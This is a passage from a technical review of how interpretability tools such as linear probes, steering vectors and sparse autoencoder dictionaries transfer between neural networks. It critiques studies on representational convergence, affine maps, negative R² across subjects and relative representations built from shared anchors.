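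where *μ* is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of their *D* main directions. They also prove that if a linear probe reads a concept perfectly from one model, the error of the best probe in the other is at most proportional to *δ*². A small KL divergence implies a small *δ*² only if no output has a probability below some floor *τ*, and the bound then multiplies the divergence by 4(log *τ*)²/*τ*. With 50,000 tokens *τ* is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

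A model can copy another's answers closely and still lack a direction that a probe needs. Nielsen and colleagues trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" that classified birds and whose activations also encoded attributes such as crest colour. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities under KL divergence classified the birds well, but linear probes on their activations identified attributes only slightly better than chance (3%). When students matched the logits instead, probe accuracy for the better of two variants came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's.

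### When a rotation is enough

Contrastive models learn from pairs. CLIP, the best-known example, learns from photographs and their captions. One network turns the photograph into a vector of length 1, another does the same for the caption, and training raises the inner product for true pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, so two CLIP models can differ by at least a rotation.

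*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) finds that the vectors of independently trained image-text models differ by little more than a rotation. After subtracting the mean, a rotation fitted only on photographs aligned the models' vectors for both photographs and captions. The fit to captions was not guaranteed, because photographs and captions occupy separate regions in such models, and a map that fits one region need not fit the other.

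Their argument starts from the best possible score for a photograph *x* and a caption *y*:

*s*(*x*, *y*) = log[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))] + constant

This compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. If two models have the same inner products between a suitable set of photographs and captions, we can solve for a linear map between the models as in the proof above. Since every vector has length 1 before and after the map is applied, the map must be a rotation.

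Unlike Roeder and colleagues, they allow the training data to differ. They treat each dataset as a selection from one underlying distribution *p\**:

*p*ₐ(*x*, *y*) ∝ *u*ₐ(*x*) *v*ₐ(*y*) *p\**(*x*, *y*)

The weights *u*ₐ and *v*ₐ describe how dataset *a* favours some photographs and some captions. They cancel in the ratio above, so models trained on different selections still have the same best scores up to a constant.

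The cancellation depends on two assumptions. First, all weights must be positive, so neither dataset can leave out a kind of photograph entirely. Second, the average chance that a caption passes the selection must be the same for every photograph. A safety filter on text, which Gupta and colleagues mention as an example of selection, would break the second assumption because it would reject more captions of violent photographs than of landscapes. The argument does not apply to a collection of molecules, which is not a selection of captioned photographs.

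*InfoNCE* (2024) reaches a related result without a second dataset. It assumes that an invertible function produces the data from hidden variables spread evenly over a sphere. Under these assumptions, contrastive training recovers the hidden variables up to rotations within groups of variables.

### The claim that capable models converge anyway

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, they converge on the same statistical model of reality, even if their training data and objectives differ. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formulates this idea in terms of a hidden state of the world, from which separate processes generate pictures, text and other data. Learning reverses these processes and recovers the hidden state, up to some transformation. Dictionary learning methods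 must also assume that this state is sparse, with only a few of its features active at a time.

The evidence consists of alignment scores. Take *n* inputs that both models can process in some form, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other. Nearest-neighbour overlap asks whether the models agree about which inputs are most alike:

overlap = (1/*nk*) Σᵢ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)|

Here *N*ᴬ(*i*) is the set of the *k* inputs closest to input *i* in model A, *N*ᴮ(*i*) is the same set for model B, and the bars denote the number of inputs the two sets share.

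Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the similarities at once. Subtract the mean from each model's activations and make a table *K* of the inner products between every two inputs. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ *K*ᴬᵢⱼ*K*ᴮᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ(*K*ᴬᵢⱼ)² · Σᵢⱼ(*K*ᴮᵢⱼ)²)

which is the cosine between the two tables, read as long lists of numbers.

Networks A and B, which differ by a quarter turn, score 1 on both measures. For A and C, CKA is 0.73 and the overlap with *k* = 2 is 0.75, even though an exact linear map connects them. Unrelated networks would have an average overlap of 0.67, because each picture's two neighbours come from only three other pictures. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what score to expect by chance.

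*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the main studies in the dispute. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap between vision and language models, measured on photographs and captions, rises as the models become more capable. This is good evidence that models can come to overlap without sharing a type of input. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, often about the same everyday things, so the finding is weak evidence about models of molecules or fluids.

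Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the scores for chance. They shuffled the inputs of one model, so that a photograph no longer met its own caption, and computed the scores again many times. A high quantile of these scores serves as the threshold *c*:

calibrated score = (score − *c*) / (highest possible score − *c*)

with 0 for anything below the threshold. After this correction, neighbour overlap still grew with model size, while CKA largely stopped growing. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge only on local neighbourhoods, which they call the Aristotelian view.

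Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove the trend. Gröger and colleagues took the maximum score over all pairs of layers and then calibrated it. The threshold must then be high enough for the layer pair with the highest chance level, even if another pair produced the real maximum. Chance levels also rise as activations spread over more dimensions. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the trend of CKA with size from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop Shi and colleagues could predict from each model's activations alone. When they instead calibrated CKA at a fixed depth, either halfway through or at the last layer, the trend kept its original sign. They consider global convergence an open question, which seems right, since scores can trend upward and still level off well short of agreement.

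Koepke and colleagues (2026) also challenged the neighbour evidence in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They found that overlap collapses on larger evaluation sets unless *k* grows in proportion, and they infer that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to scale. Ten neighbours among 1,000 photographs are the closest 1%, but among 100,000 they are the closest 0.01%, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. When *k* was a fixed share of the set, overlap stayed nearly stable. This explains the collapse but doesn't really refute Koepke and colleagues, because two models that agree about the closest 1% and disagree about the closest 0.01% share coarse structure but not fine structure.

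Shi and colleagues argue that the studies conflict because they use criteria of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every set of neighbours. But two models can agree on the order and still disagree on the distances. The Platonic claim amounts to agreement on a strong criterion, while its evidence comes from neighbour sets, one of the weaker criteria. Shi and colleagues also tried to predict from the training objective which criteria two models would meet. Their main predictions held in simple theoretical models, but several failed in trained networks.

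Others object to inferring shared meaning from similar geometry. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the models are converging to. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs for dogs and also for horses in bad light, its correlation with dogs does not settle whether it represents dogs or a wider category that includes both. Two models could share such a state and score as perfectly aligned, but the meaning of a probe transferred between them would still be uncertain.

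### Does a high score mean that a tool will transfer?

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, connect alignment scores to stitching, which here joins model 1's early layers to model 2's late layers. They prove that kernel alignment, of which CKA is the centred version, bounds how much the hybrid's loss exceeds model 2's own if the late layers are Lipschitz. The late layers are Lipschitz if, for some constant *λ*, moving an activation by a distance *t* changes their output by at most *λt*.

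The simplest case shows how such a bound works. Suppose model 2's activations vary equally in all their directions, with total variance *V*. The best affine map from model 1 then explains at least a share CKA² of this variance. If changing the output by some amount changes the loss by at most *c* times that amount, then

excess loss ≤ *cλ*√(*V*(1 − CKA²))

The excess is zero at a CKA of 1, but at 0.9 the map may fail to explain 19% of the variance, and the typical error can be 44% of an activation's typical distance from the mean. The constant *λ* can also be large for a deep stack of layers, in which case the bound is weak.

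Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which makes CKA a weaker guide to whether a particular tool will transfer. For example, a target model might have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 100 others, all independent. If the source model encodes only the first direction, CKA is 0.995, but the best map explains only half of the target's variance. A probe for a concept in any of the other 100 directions would do no better than chance after transfer.

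Transfer can also be perfect when the score is only moderate, as with networks A and C. CKA, like the R² of Sadeghi and Becker's maps, weights directions by their variance, so the one direction a probe uses may contribute very little to either score.

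## A map fitted on one subject and used on another

In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, maps between language models had an R² far below zero when fitted on one subject and tested on another. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the models handle verbal and mathematical questions in orthogonal subspaces (sets of directions at right angles to each other). If so, a map fitted on one kind of text would be useless for tools that concern another. But a less dramatic explanation fits their results equally well.

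### Replacing one model's state with another's

The experiment paired five source models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with four target models of 1 to 3.8 billion. For each of the 20 pairs, Armstrong and colleagues recorded both models' activations at the last token of each question, scaled them to length 1, and fitted a map by ridge regression. They wanted to use the source model to correct the target's mistakes. On questions that only the source model had answered correctly, they changed the target's activation *h* to

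(1 − α)*h* + α‖*h*‖(*Mx* + *p*)

where *x* is the source model's activation and ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. With α = 1, the prediction replaces the target's state entirely. Smaller values blend the two.

On average, this corrected 25.2% of the mistakes on TruthfulQA and 25.5% of those on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. These are the best results from 128 combinations of layers and α for each pair, so settings chosen in advance should correct fewer. The paper also doesn't report correction rates for random vectors of the same size, so we can't tell how many mistakes any disturbance that large would fix. On arithmetic, a quarter-strength blend was almost always best, and values of α from 0.8 upward corrected nothing.

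The correlation between a map's R² and its correction rate was about −0.07. Armstrong and colleagues infer that the direction of the predicted activation matters more than the variance explained, but they did not measure directions. The maps may have been too similar in R² to show an effect, since the best R² for each pair was between 0.62 and 0.68. If the correlation was computed over the 20 pairs, its 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about −0.50 to 0.38.

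The test across subjects used layers three quarters of the way through both models. At that depth, the average R² within a subject was 0.34 for TruthfulQA and 0.26 for GSM8K. These are the right figures to compare with the results across subjects, rather than the 0.50 and 0.40 in the abstract. The maps were fitted on 200 questions and tested on 100. Each row for a single model in the table averages over the five source models.

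| Target model | Fitted and tested on GSM8K | Fitted on TruthfulQA, tested on GSM8K | Fitted and tested on TruthfulQA | Fitted on GSM8K, tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.21 | −2.63 | 0.38 | −1.13 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | −8.05 | 0.40 | −3.02 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.30 | −2.78 | 0.31 | −1.21 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.29 | −1.85 | 0.29 | −1.56 |
| All four | 0.26 | −3.83 | 0.34 | −1.73 |

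### How R² becomes so negative

R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target activations. The error has two parts. The predictions may vary wrongly from one question to the next, and they may all be off by the same displacement. Let *u* be the share of variance that remains unexplained once the displacement is removed, and let *d* be the length of the displacement in standard deviations of the target activations. Then

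R² = 1 − (*u* + *d*²)

Suppose a map leaves 60% of the variance unexplained and also shifts every prediction by a constant 2.05 standard deviations. R² is then 1 − (0.6 + 2.05²) ≈ −3.8, almost exactly the average for maps fitted on TruthfulQA and tested on GSM8K. But the shift doesn't affect how well the predictions correlate with the true activations, because adding a constant never changes a correlation.

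If the subspaces are orthogonal, the map makes the same prediction for every arithmetic problem, because ridge regression gives no weight to directions in which the fitting data do not vary. In that case *u* is 1, and R² would be 0 without a displacement. A displacement of 1.95 standard deviations, nearly the same as before, would lower it to −3.8. R² therefore cannot be used to distinguish a map that explains 40% of the variance from one that explains none.

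The lowest R², −8.17, requires predictions that are displaced or far too spread out. Armstrong and colleagues interpret it as a prediction that points almost exactly the wrong way, but if every prediction were the mirror image of the true activation about the mean, each error would be twice the activation's distance from the mean, and R² would be 1 − 4 = −3. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs, whose predictions vary arbitrarily but have about the right average, scored only −0.27 on TruthfulQA and −0.22 on GSM8K.

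Such a displacement can arise even when one affine map relates the two models perfectly. Suppose we fit a map from network A to network C in the shapes-and-colours example, using only the red pictures. In A, the red square is (1, 1) and the red circle is (−1, 1). In C, they are (3, 1) and (1, 1). The second number in A is 1 for every red picture, so even a tiny ridge penalty sets its coefficients to zero. The fitted map is *y*₁ = *x*₁ + 2 and *y*₂ = 1, apart from negligible shrinkage.

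| Picture | Activation in A | Activation in C | Predicted activation in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (3, 1) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) | (1, 1) |

Both predictions are off by (4, 2). The predicted difference between square and circle is exactly right, so *u* is 0, but *d*² is 16 + 4 = 20 and R² is −19. The map has no information about how blue pictures differ from red ones, so it predicts the activations of red pictures.

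The results for individual models look like this kind of error. When the maps were fitted on TruthfulQA and tested on GSM8K, the average for each source model was between −3.7 and −4.0, while the averages for the target models ranged from −1.9 to −8.1. If predictions for arithmetic problems stay near the target's average activation on TruthfulQA, the error depends mainly on the distance between the target's average activations for the two subjects, and hardly on the source model. One could measure this distance in the target without fitting a map.

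R² also depended on depth. For the pair Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, it averaged −11.5 in the middle of the target model and −3.1 near the end. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that an error in the middle has more layers to spread through, but that cannot explain these figures, which compare predicted and true activations at the layer itself, before any later layer runs. The average activations for the two subjects may just be further apart in the middle of the model, relative to how much activations vary there.

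### What a displacement does to each tool

State replacement inserts the whole prediction into the target, including the displacement. In the example, replacing C's state for the blue square with the prediction gives C the state for the red square. For a steering vector, the displacement cancels, just as the map's offset does, so the map correctly transfers the circle-to-square vector (2, 0) to C as (2, 0). The displacement also doesn't change a probe's ranking.

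A map fitted on one subject can therefore work for steering on another, even with a negative R². *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) reports that its linear maps carried steering vectors between language models across various concepts. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) subtracted each model's mean activation, fitted a rotation between models on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and used it to carry emotion vectors. The rotation recovered correspondences between emotions without any pictures from emotion datasets.

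But the matrix can fail too. The vector that turns a blue picture red is (0, 2) in A and should become (4, 2) in C. The map fitted on red pictures sends it to (0, 0), so the transferred vector has no effect. Something similar probably happened in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, where maps fitted only on arithmetic kept just 15% of the benefit of a direction for picking correct answers. A displacement cannot explain that loss, because the direction is used only to rank the candidate answers. The arithmetic problems presumably varied too little along the directions that mattered.

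### Two checks

Re-centring removes the displacement without refitting the matrix. One runs unlabelled arithmetic problems through both models, takes the mean activations *x̄* and *ȳ*, and predicts

*y* ≈ *ȳ* + *M*(*x* − *x̄*)

with the matrix *M* fitted on TruthfulQA. A second check is to fit one map on both subjects and compare it with separate maps. Together the checks separate three explanations:

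| Explanation | R² after re-centring | One map fitted on both subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Only the averages are displaced | Rises to about the level within a subject | Fits both |
| The subjects vary along perpendicular directions | Rises to about 0 | Fits both |
| The models correspond differently in each subject | Stays low, possibly below 0 | Fits worse than separate maps |

*Thinking in Different Spaces* contains neither check and does not measure the angles between the supposed subspaces. It also does not test whether a map fitted on one subject can still correct mistakes on the other. This last omission is serious because the paper itself reports that R² does not predict correction.

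*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* does include the joint fit. For each pair of models, it compares one map fitted on 5,400 prompts, 600 from each of nine subjects, with nine maps each fitted on one subject. The joint map did as well as the separate ones at every depth. On a subject missing from the fitting data, R² averaged about −0.59. So a pair of models does not need a different map for each subject, but the fitting data have to include the subjects the map will be used on. The subjects could still lie in perpendicular subspaces, since a single matrix can treat perpendicular directions independently, and re-centring would settle whether they do.

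Some of the missing coverage may be due to small samples. With the mean subtracted, activations from 200 questions vary in at most 199 independent directions. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions and Llama 3 70B has 8,192, so a map fitted on 200 questions misses at least 94% of the directions in the first model and 97% in the second. Many of those directions may hardly matter, but a new subject can easily use some that do. In the study of nine subjects, a joint map fitted on 600 prompts did worse than the one fitted on 5,400 prompts from the same subjects.

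### Dictionaries depend on their training text

A dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. Changing this text affects results even within a single model, where no map is involved. The forum post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (SAE is short for sparse autoencoder) compares two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One was trained on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots.

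| Dictionary's training text | Test text | Variance explained | Active features per token | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 57 | 0.39 |
| Web | Chat | 75.4% | 75 | 0.50 |
| Web | Web | 80.8% | 63 | 0.28 |
| Chat | Web | 74.2% | 71 | 0.62 |

On unfamiliar text, each dictionary used more features and explained less variance, though still over 90% as much as the dictionary trained on that kind of text. The loss was much greater when the post used the dictionaries to rebuild one specific concept, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and governs whether the model refuses. A single feature of the chat dictionary approximated this direction about as well as 32 features of the web dictionary. Harmful instructions are rare in web text, and a dictionary of limited size gains little from a feature that is seldom active.

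The text used to train the dictionary mattered more than the choice of model. A dictionary trained on chat text in the base model (the model before chat training) reproduced the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on web text in the chat model. The post describes its results as preliminary, and they come from only one dictionary for each combination of model and text.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tested a dictionary on text that differs more from its training text. The dictionary, for Qwen2.5 7B, was trained on educational web pages. It explained 72% of the variance on such pages, 69% on United Nations debates, 57% on chemistry and 46% on Russian text.

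A low score alone does not prove that features are missing, because some texts are harder to reconstruct than others. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which provides dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, reports the smallest losses on formulaic mathematics and the largest on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. The paper suggests that the dictionaries may have done badly on the proceedings because they were trained mostly on English text, but the good result on mathematics probably comes from how repetitive that text is.

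To find out how much the first dictionary was missing, Koriagin and colleagues trained a small second dictionary of 1,024 features on its errors. Adding the second dictionary's output raised the explained variance to 72% on chemistry and 73% on Russian, with about five more active features per token. Most of the shortfall was therefore structure that a dictionary could learn. Results on general text hardly changed. When they retrained the whole dictionary on the debates, it explained 85% of the variance on the debates but only 52% on general text.

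A specialised dictionary can use all its features for one subject. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 on medical questions and answers. These explained about 15% to 20% more variance than general dictionaries of the same size. Most of the text was exam questions in a uniform format, which may account for part of the gain. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tests how well features separate the meanings of ambiguous words. In that test, dictionaries trained on text from the test's own domain had higher precision but lower recall than those trained on general text.

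Reconstruction scores do not show whether two dictionaries contain the same features. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a forum post, counts a feature as matched if the other dictionary has one with a sufficiently similar direction. For GPT-2 small, 29% of features matched between dictionaries trained on the Pile and RedPajama, two broad text collections, but only 6% matched between dictionaries trained on RedPajama and TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories.

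These figures need a baseline, because dictionaries trained on identical text also differ. In the same post, about 55% of features matched when only the random starting values changed. The baseline can be far lower in larger dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Unfamiliar text can lower it further. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that two runs on Pythia 2.8B agreed on 29% of features with text the model had generated, and on 13% with a collection of instructions unlike its training data. But in other models, self-generated text generally gave slightly less agreement than ordinary web text, so familiarity cannot be the only factor.

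A transferred dictionary can therefore do badly on a new subject even if the map is perfect. It makes sense to first run the original dictionary on the new text in the source model. If it explains only 57% of the variance on chemistry there, a similar figure in the target model is not evidence against the map.

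## Relative representations: describing an input by its similarity to shared anchors

An affine map serves only one pair of models in one direction, so Armstrong and colleagues needed maps for 110 ordered pairs to connect 11 language models. Moschella and colleagues avoid this by changing what the tool receives. They choose a set of anchors, inputs with known counterparts in both models, and describe every other input by how similar it is to each anchor. If *x* is the activation of an input and *a*₁ to *aₖ* are the activations of the anchors, the relative representation is

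*r*(*x*) = (cos(*x*, *a*₁), …, cos(*x*, *aₖ*))

The list has one number per anchor, whatever the model's width. A probe trained on these lists in the source model can be applied to lists computed from the target model's activations. However, an existing probe for raw activations will not work. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) points out that the tool has to be trained from scratch on similarities at least once.

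### Three anchors

Suppose the source model has three anchors at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−4, 3), and a new input at (4, 3). The input's cosine similarities to the anchors are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.28. A simple probe might subtract the second similarity from the first, which gives 0.2.

Suppose the target model's activations are the source model's, rotated by a quarter turn and doubled in length. The anchors are now at (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (−6, −8), and the input is at (−6, 8). All three cosines stay the same, so the probe still gives 0.2. The table shows what happens if the target space differs from the source in other ways.

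| Target space | Input | Similarities to the anchors | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn, doubled | (−6, 8) | 0.80, 0.60, −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Second number tripled | (4, 9) | 0.41, 0.91, 0.67 | −0.51 |
| Second number added to the first | (7, 3) | 0.92, 0.93, 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Everything shifted by (−4, 0) | (0, 3) | 0.00, 0.24, 0.35 | −0.24 |

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, so it stays the same when the activations are rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled. Stretching the activations along one axis or shearing them changes the angles, and so does shifting them, because the angles are measured from the origin.

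Subtracting each model's mean activation removes a shift between models, but not a stretch or a slant. Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation inside most networks to keep activations centred, while Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues subtract the mean explicitly in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024).

### Across languages, architectures and image models

The cross-language test used four RoBERTa models, one each for English, Spanish, French and Japanese. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on one model's activations to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then tested it on another model's activations for reviews in that model's language. The anchors were either English reviews and their machine translations or 768 Wikipedia sentences available in all four languages. The table gives weighted F1 scores, which are similar to accuracy,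 and the last three columns average over the three other languages.

| Classifier's language | Same language, raw activations | Other languages, raw activations | Other languages, translated reviews as anchors | Other languages, Wikipedia anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | 49% | 76% | 72% |
| Spanish | 92% | 45% | 75% | 71% |
| French | 88% | 51% | 78% | 72% |
| Japanese | 83% | 55% | 72% | 64% |

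With 50% as the baseline, retention is about 65% with translated reviews as anchors and 51% with Wikipedia sentences. This is a harder test than the FastText and Word2Vec one, because the models learned from text in different languages. The distance between languages also seems to affect accuracy. With translated reviews, the English classifier scored 83% on Spanish, 78% on French and 66% on Japanese.

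Results for single combinations are less reliable than the averages. Raw activations scored from 33% to 66%, even though there is no reason to expect different models' activations to match. The Japanese classifier scored slightly higher on the French model's raw activations (66%) than with Wikipedia anchors (64%), presumably by luck.

Moschella and colleagues tested transfer across architectures with four English language models: ELECTRA, RoBERTa and two versions of BERT. On TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type, classifiers trained on similarities scored 88% with the model that produced their training data and 76% with another. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, they scored 97% and 80%. The 80% figure has a standard deviation of 21 points, so some combinations of classifier and model must have failed badly.

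They also joined four image models to each other's classifiers. Three of the models were trained on ImageNet, and the fourth, ViT-Base, was also trained on the much larger JFT-300M collection. All the classifiers took similarities to the anchors as input, and the scores below are again weighted F1.

| Classifier trained on | CIFAR-100, own model | CIFAR-100, average of the other three | ImageNet, own model | ImageNet, average of the other three |
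|---|---|---|---|---|
| RexNet | 80% | 56% | 73% | 41% |
| ViT-Base | 92% | 81% | 79% | 41% |
| ViT-Base with ResNet-50 | 91% | 83% | 82% | 59% |
| ViT-Small | 89% | 78% | 76% | 44% |

The CIFAR-100 figures are for 20 broad categories and the ImageNet figures are for 1,000 narrow ones. Fine distinctions transfer less well even when the photographs are the same. With RexNet's activations, the ViT-Base classifier scored 77% on CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories but 58% on its 100 narrow ones, compared with 92% and 87% with ViT-Base's own activations.

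A high cosine between two models' descriptions can hide this loss. The average cosine between ViT-Base's and ViT-Small's descriptions of the same CIFAR-10 image was 0.97, higher than the 0.86 for word vectors. But the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if every item's nearest match is its own counterpart, was only about 0.3 for the images, compared with at least 0.94 for the words. CIFAR-10 has many similar pictures, which makes the matching harder, but much of the 0.97 must still come from something that all the images' descriptions share.

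More recent work uses anchors beyond classifiers. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes using them to join parts of separately trained control policies and to align brain scans of different people who looked at the same pictures.

### How many anchors, and which ones

Each anchor adds one number to the description. If a model has 1,000 dimensions and there are 300 anchors, the description omits any part of an activation that is perpendicular to all 300. Duplicate anchors add no information. When Moschella and colleagues left the image model unchanged and varied only the number of anchors, accuracy rose steadily as the number increased. Results were less stable when they trained a network and its classifier together on similarities.

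They also suggest that the RexNet classifier did poorly because there were too few anchors, since RexNet was the only model with more dimensions than there were anchors. This explanation fits the results on CIFAR-100, where the RexNet classifier lost the most, but not those on ImageNet, where the ViT-Base classifier lost more.

Random anchors work about as well as carefully chosen ones, as long as they cover the space. From FastText to Word2Vec, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.94 both with random words as anchors and with words chosen to be far apart. It fell to 0.84 with anchors taken from the most common words.

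In *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization*, Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues (2024) tried to make each anchor more useful. They study devices that send each other activations instead of raw data, so every anchor makes the message longer. They grouped the source model's activations into clusters, picked five inputs from each cluster, and averaged their activations to make one anchor. The other model averages its own activations for the same five inputs. In tests on small photographs in 200 categories, these anchors beat random ones in almost every experiment.

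Anchors need not resemble the test data. On product reviews, using Wikipedia sentences as anchors instead of translated reviews lowers scores by only about five points on average. Moschella and colleagues attribute this to the models' broad training, which lets them represent both kinds of text properly.

An anchor that is unusual for one of the models can make the relative representation unreliable. Suppose the source model distinguishes 50 anchors that are unlike anything in the target model's training data, and the target gives all 50 nearly the same activation. Any input is then almost equally similar to all 50 in the target, while its similarities to them vary in the source, so a probe that relies on these similarities receives meaningless numbers from the target. Choosing anchors that are well spread in the source model does not prevent this. One can look for such anchors without labels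 by comparing each anchor's similarities to the other anchors across the two models.

### Back to ordinary activations

A list of similarities is enough for a probe or a classifier, but a steering vector has to be added to an actual activation, and a dictionary has to rebuild one. Maiorca and colleagues therefore solve for the target activation that would have the given similarities to the target's anchors. If the rows of *B* are the target's anchors, scaled to length 1, the solution is

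*ŷ* = *B*⁺*r*(*x*)

where *B*⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the best least-squares solution if no exact one exists. They call this inverse relative projection. In the example with the quarter turn, the scaled anchors are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8). The similarities 0.8 and 0.6 require *ŷ* = (−0.6, 0.8), and the third similarity agrees. The true activation is (−6, 8), so the direction is right but the length is lost.

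Maiorca and colleagues restore a typical length taken from the target's anchors. They show that a wrong length usually has little effect on classification, because multiplying an activation by a positive number mostly changes the classifier's confidence rather than the category it picks. Length matters more for steering vectors and dictionaries. One could set a steering vector's strength from the target's own activations, as Chen and colleagues did, but a dictionary's detectors have thresholds, so a wrong length can turn features on or off.

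If two anchors point in almost the same direction, the inverse also turns tiny differences between the models' similarity values for those anchors into large errors in *ŷ*. Maiorca and colleagues therefore select anchors one at a time, each as close to perpendicular to the earlier ones as possible, and stop when none of the remaining anchors is distinct enough. They repeat this from several random starts and average the results. On TREC, a few nearly perpendicular anchors worked better than a larger set.

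The tests used classifiers trained on ordinary activations, with 20 combinations of model and classifier for each dataset. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92%, compared with 95% when each classifier received its own model's activations. The same comparison gave 73% and 87% on TREC, and 62% and 82% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. With the raw activations of other models as the baseline, retention ranged from 75% to 96% across seven datasets. The settings for selecting anchors differed between datasets, so tuning may account for some of these results.

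Maiorca and colleagues mapped activations for Spanish, French and Japanese sentences into an English model and found an average cosine of 0.97 with the activations of the English versions. This result is weaker than it looks, because two unrelated English sentences in that model already have an average cosine of 0.93.

### Compared with an affine map fitted on the same pairs

Inverse relative projection is a linear map in disguise, if we ignore the scaling to length 1. Suppose the models are related by *y* = *Lx* for some invertible matrix *L*. With enough anchors, least squares recovers *L*. The inverse projection instead looks for a *ŷ* that satisfies, for every anchor,

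(*Laⱼ*)*·ŷ* = *aⱼ·x*

which means that *Lᵀŷ* = *x*, so *ŷ* = (*L*⁻¹)*ᵀx*. This is the rule for carrying probes, applied to an activation. It agrees with *L* only if *L* is a rotation or reflection.

The shapes-and-colours example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the four pictures are the anchors and we transfer the red square from network A to network C. Its cosines in A with the red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle are 1, 0, 0 and −1. Solving for the activation in C gives (1.58, −1.58), which fits all four cosines exactly. But the red square in C is at (3, 1), and a negative second number in C means blue, so the result encodes the wrong colour. An affine map fitted on the same four pairs would have given exactly (3, 1).

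A probe trained on similarities has the reverse problem. If it gives anchor *j* the weight *cⱼ*, its direction in the source is the weighted sum of the source anchors, Σ*cⱼaⱼ*. In the target it becomes Σ*cⱼLaⱼ*, or *L* times the original direction. The method therefore maps probes using the rule for steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker's probes failed in Gemma under that rule, so relative representations could fail between such models even where an affine map works well. Scaling activations to length 1 changes the calculation somewhat but doesn't remove a stretch or a slant.

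One possible remedy is to whiten each model's activations first, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. Two whitened spaces related by an invertible matrix differ only by a rotation. Whitening requires good estimates of how the activations vary, and it magnifies directions that contain mostly noise.

Assuming a rotation may be less of a problem for the models in the classification tests. Maiorca and colleagues note that earlier studies, which fitted maps directly, mostly got the best results from rotations. This could partly be because a rotation has fewer free coefficients and so overfits less. Anchors are also practical because each model needs only its own activations for them. One can add a twelfth model to a group of 11 without fitting 22 new maps or running two models side by side.

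Other similarity functions preserve different information. The distance between two activations stays the same under shifts and rotations but changes with scale. Hüttebräucker and colleagues correct for scale by dividing distances by the average length of the anchors, but the result then depends on the origin again unless the activations are centred. With more anchors than dimensions, distances can determine an activation completely, including its length. To invert any similarity function, Hüttebräucker and colleagues start from a random activation and adjust it by gradient descent until its similarities match the given ones. With many anchors, this was more accurate than the pseudo-inverse. Maiorca also describes a method that combines several similarity functions, which *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* presents as an option when the kind of transformation between the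 models is unknown.

### When few pairs are available

These methods all require paired samples, which may be scarce. Maiorca describes a method that starts from a small set of known anchors and refines the correspondence with optimal transport, which matches two sets of points with the least total mismatch. He and his co-authors applied it to word vectors, image models and languages. He also describes a method that uses unpaired samples, matching the distances within one set to those within the other. Both methods work only if the two models arrange their inputs similarly, and aligning two languages without a dictionary has the same limitation.

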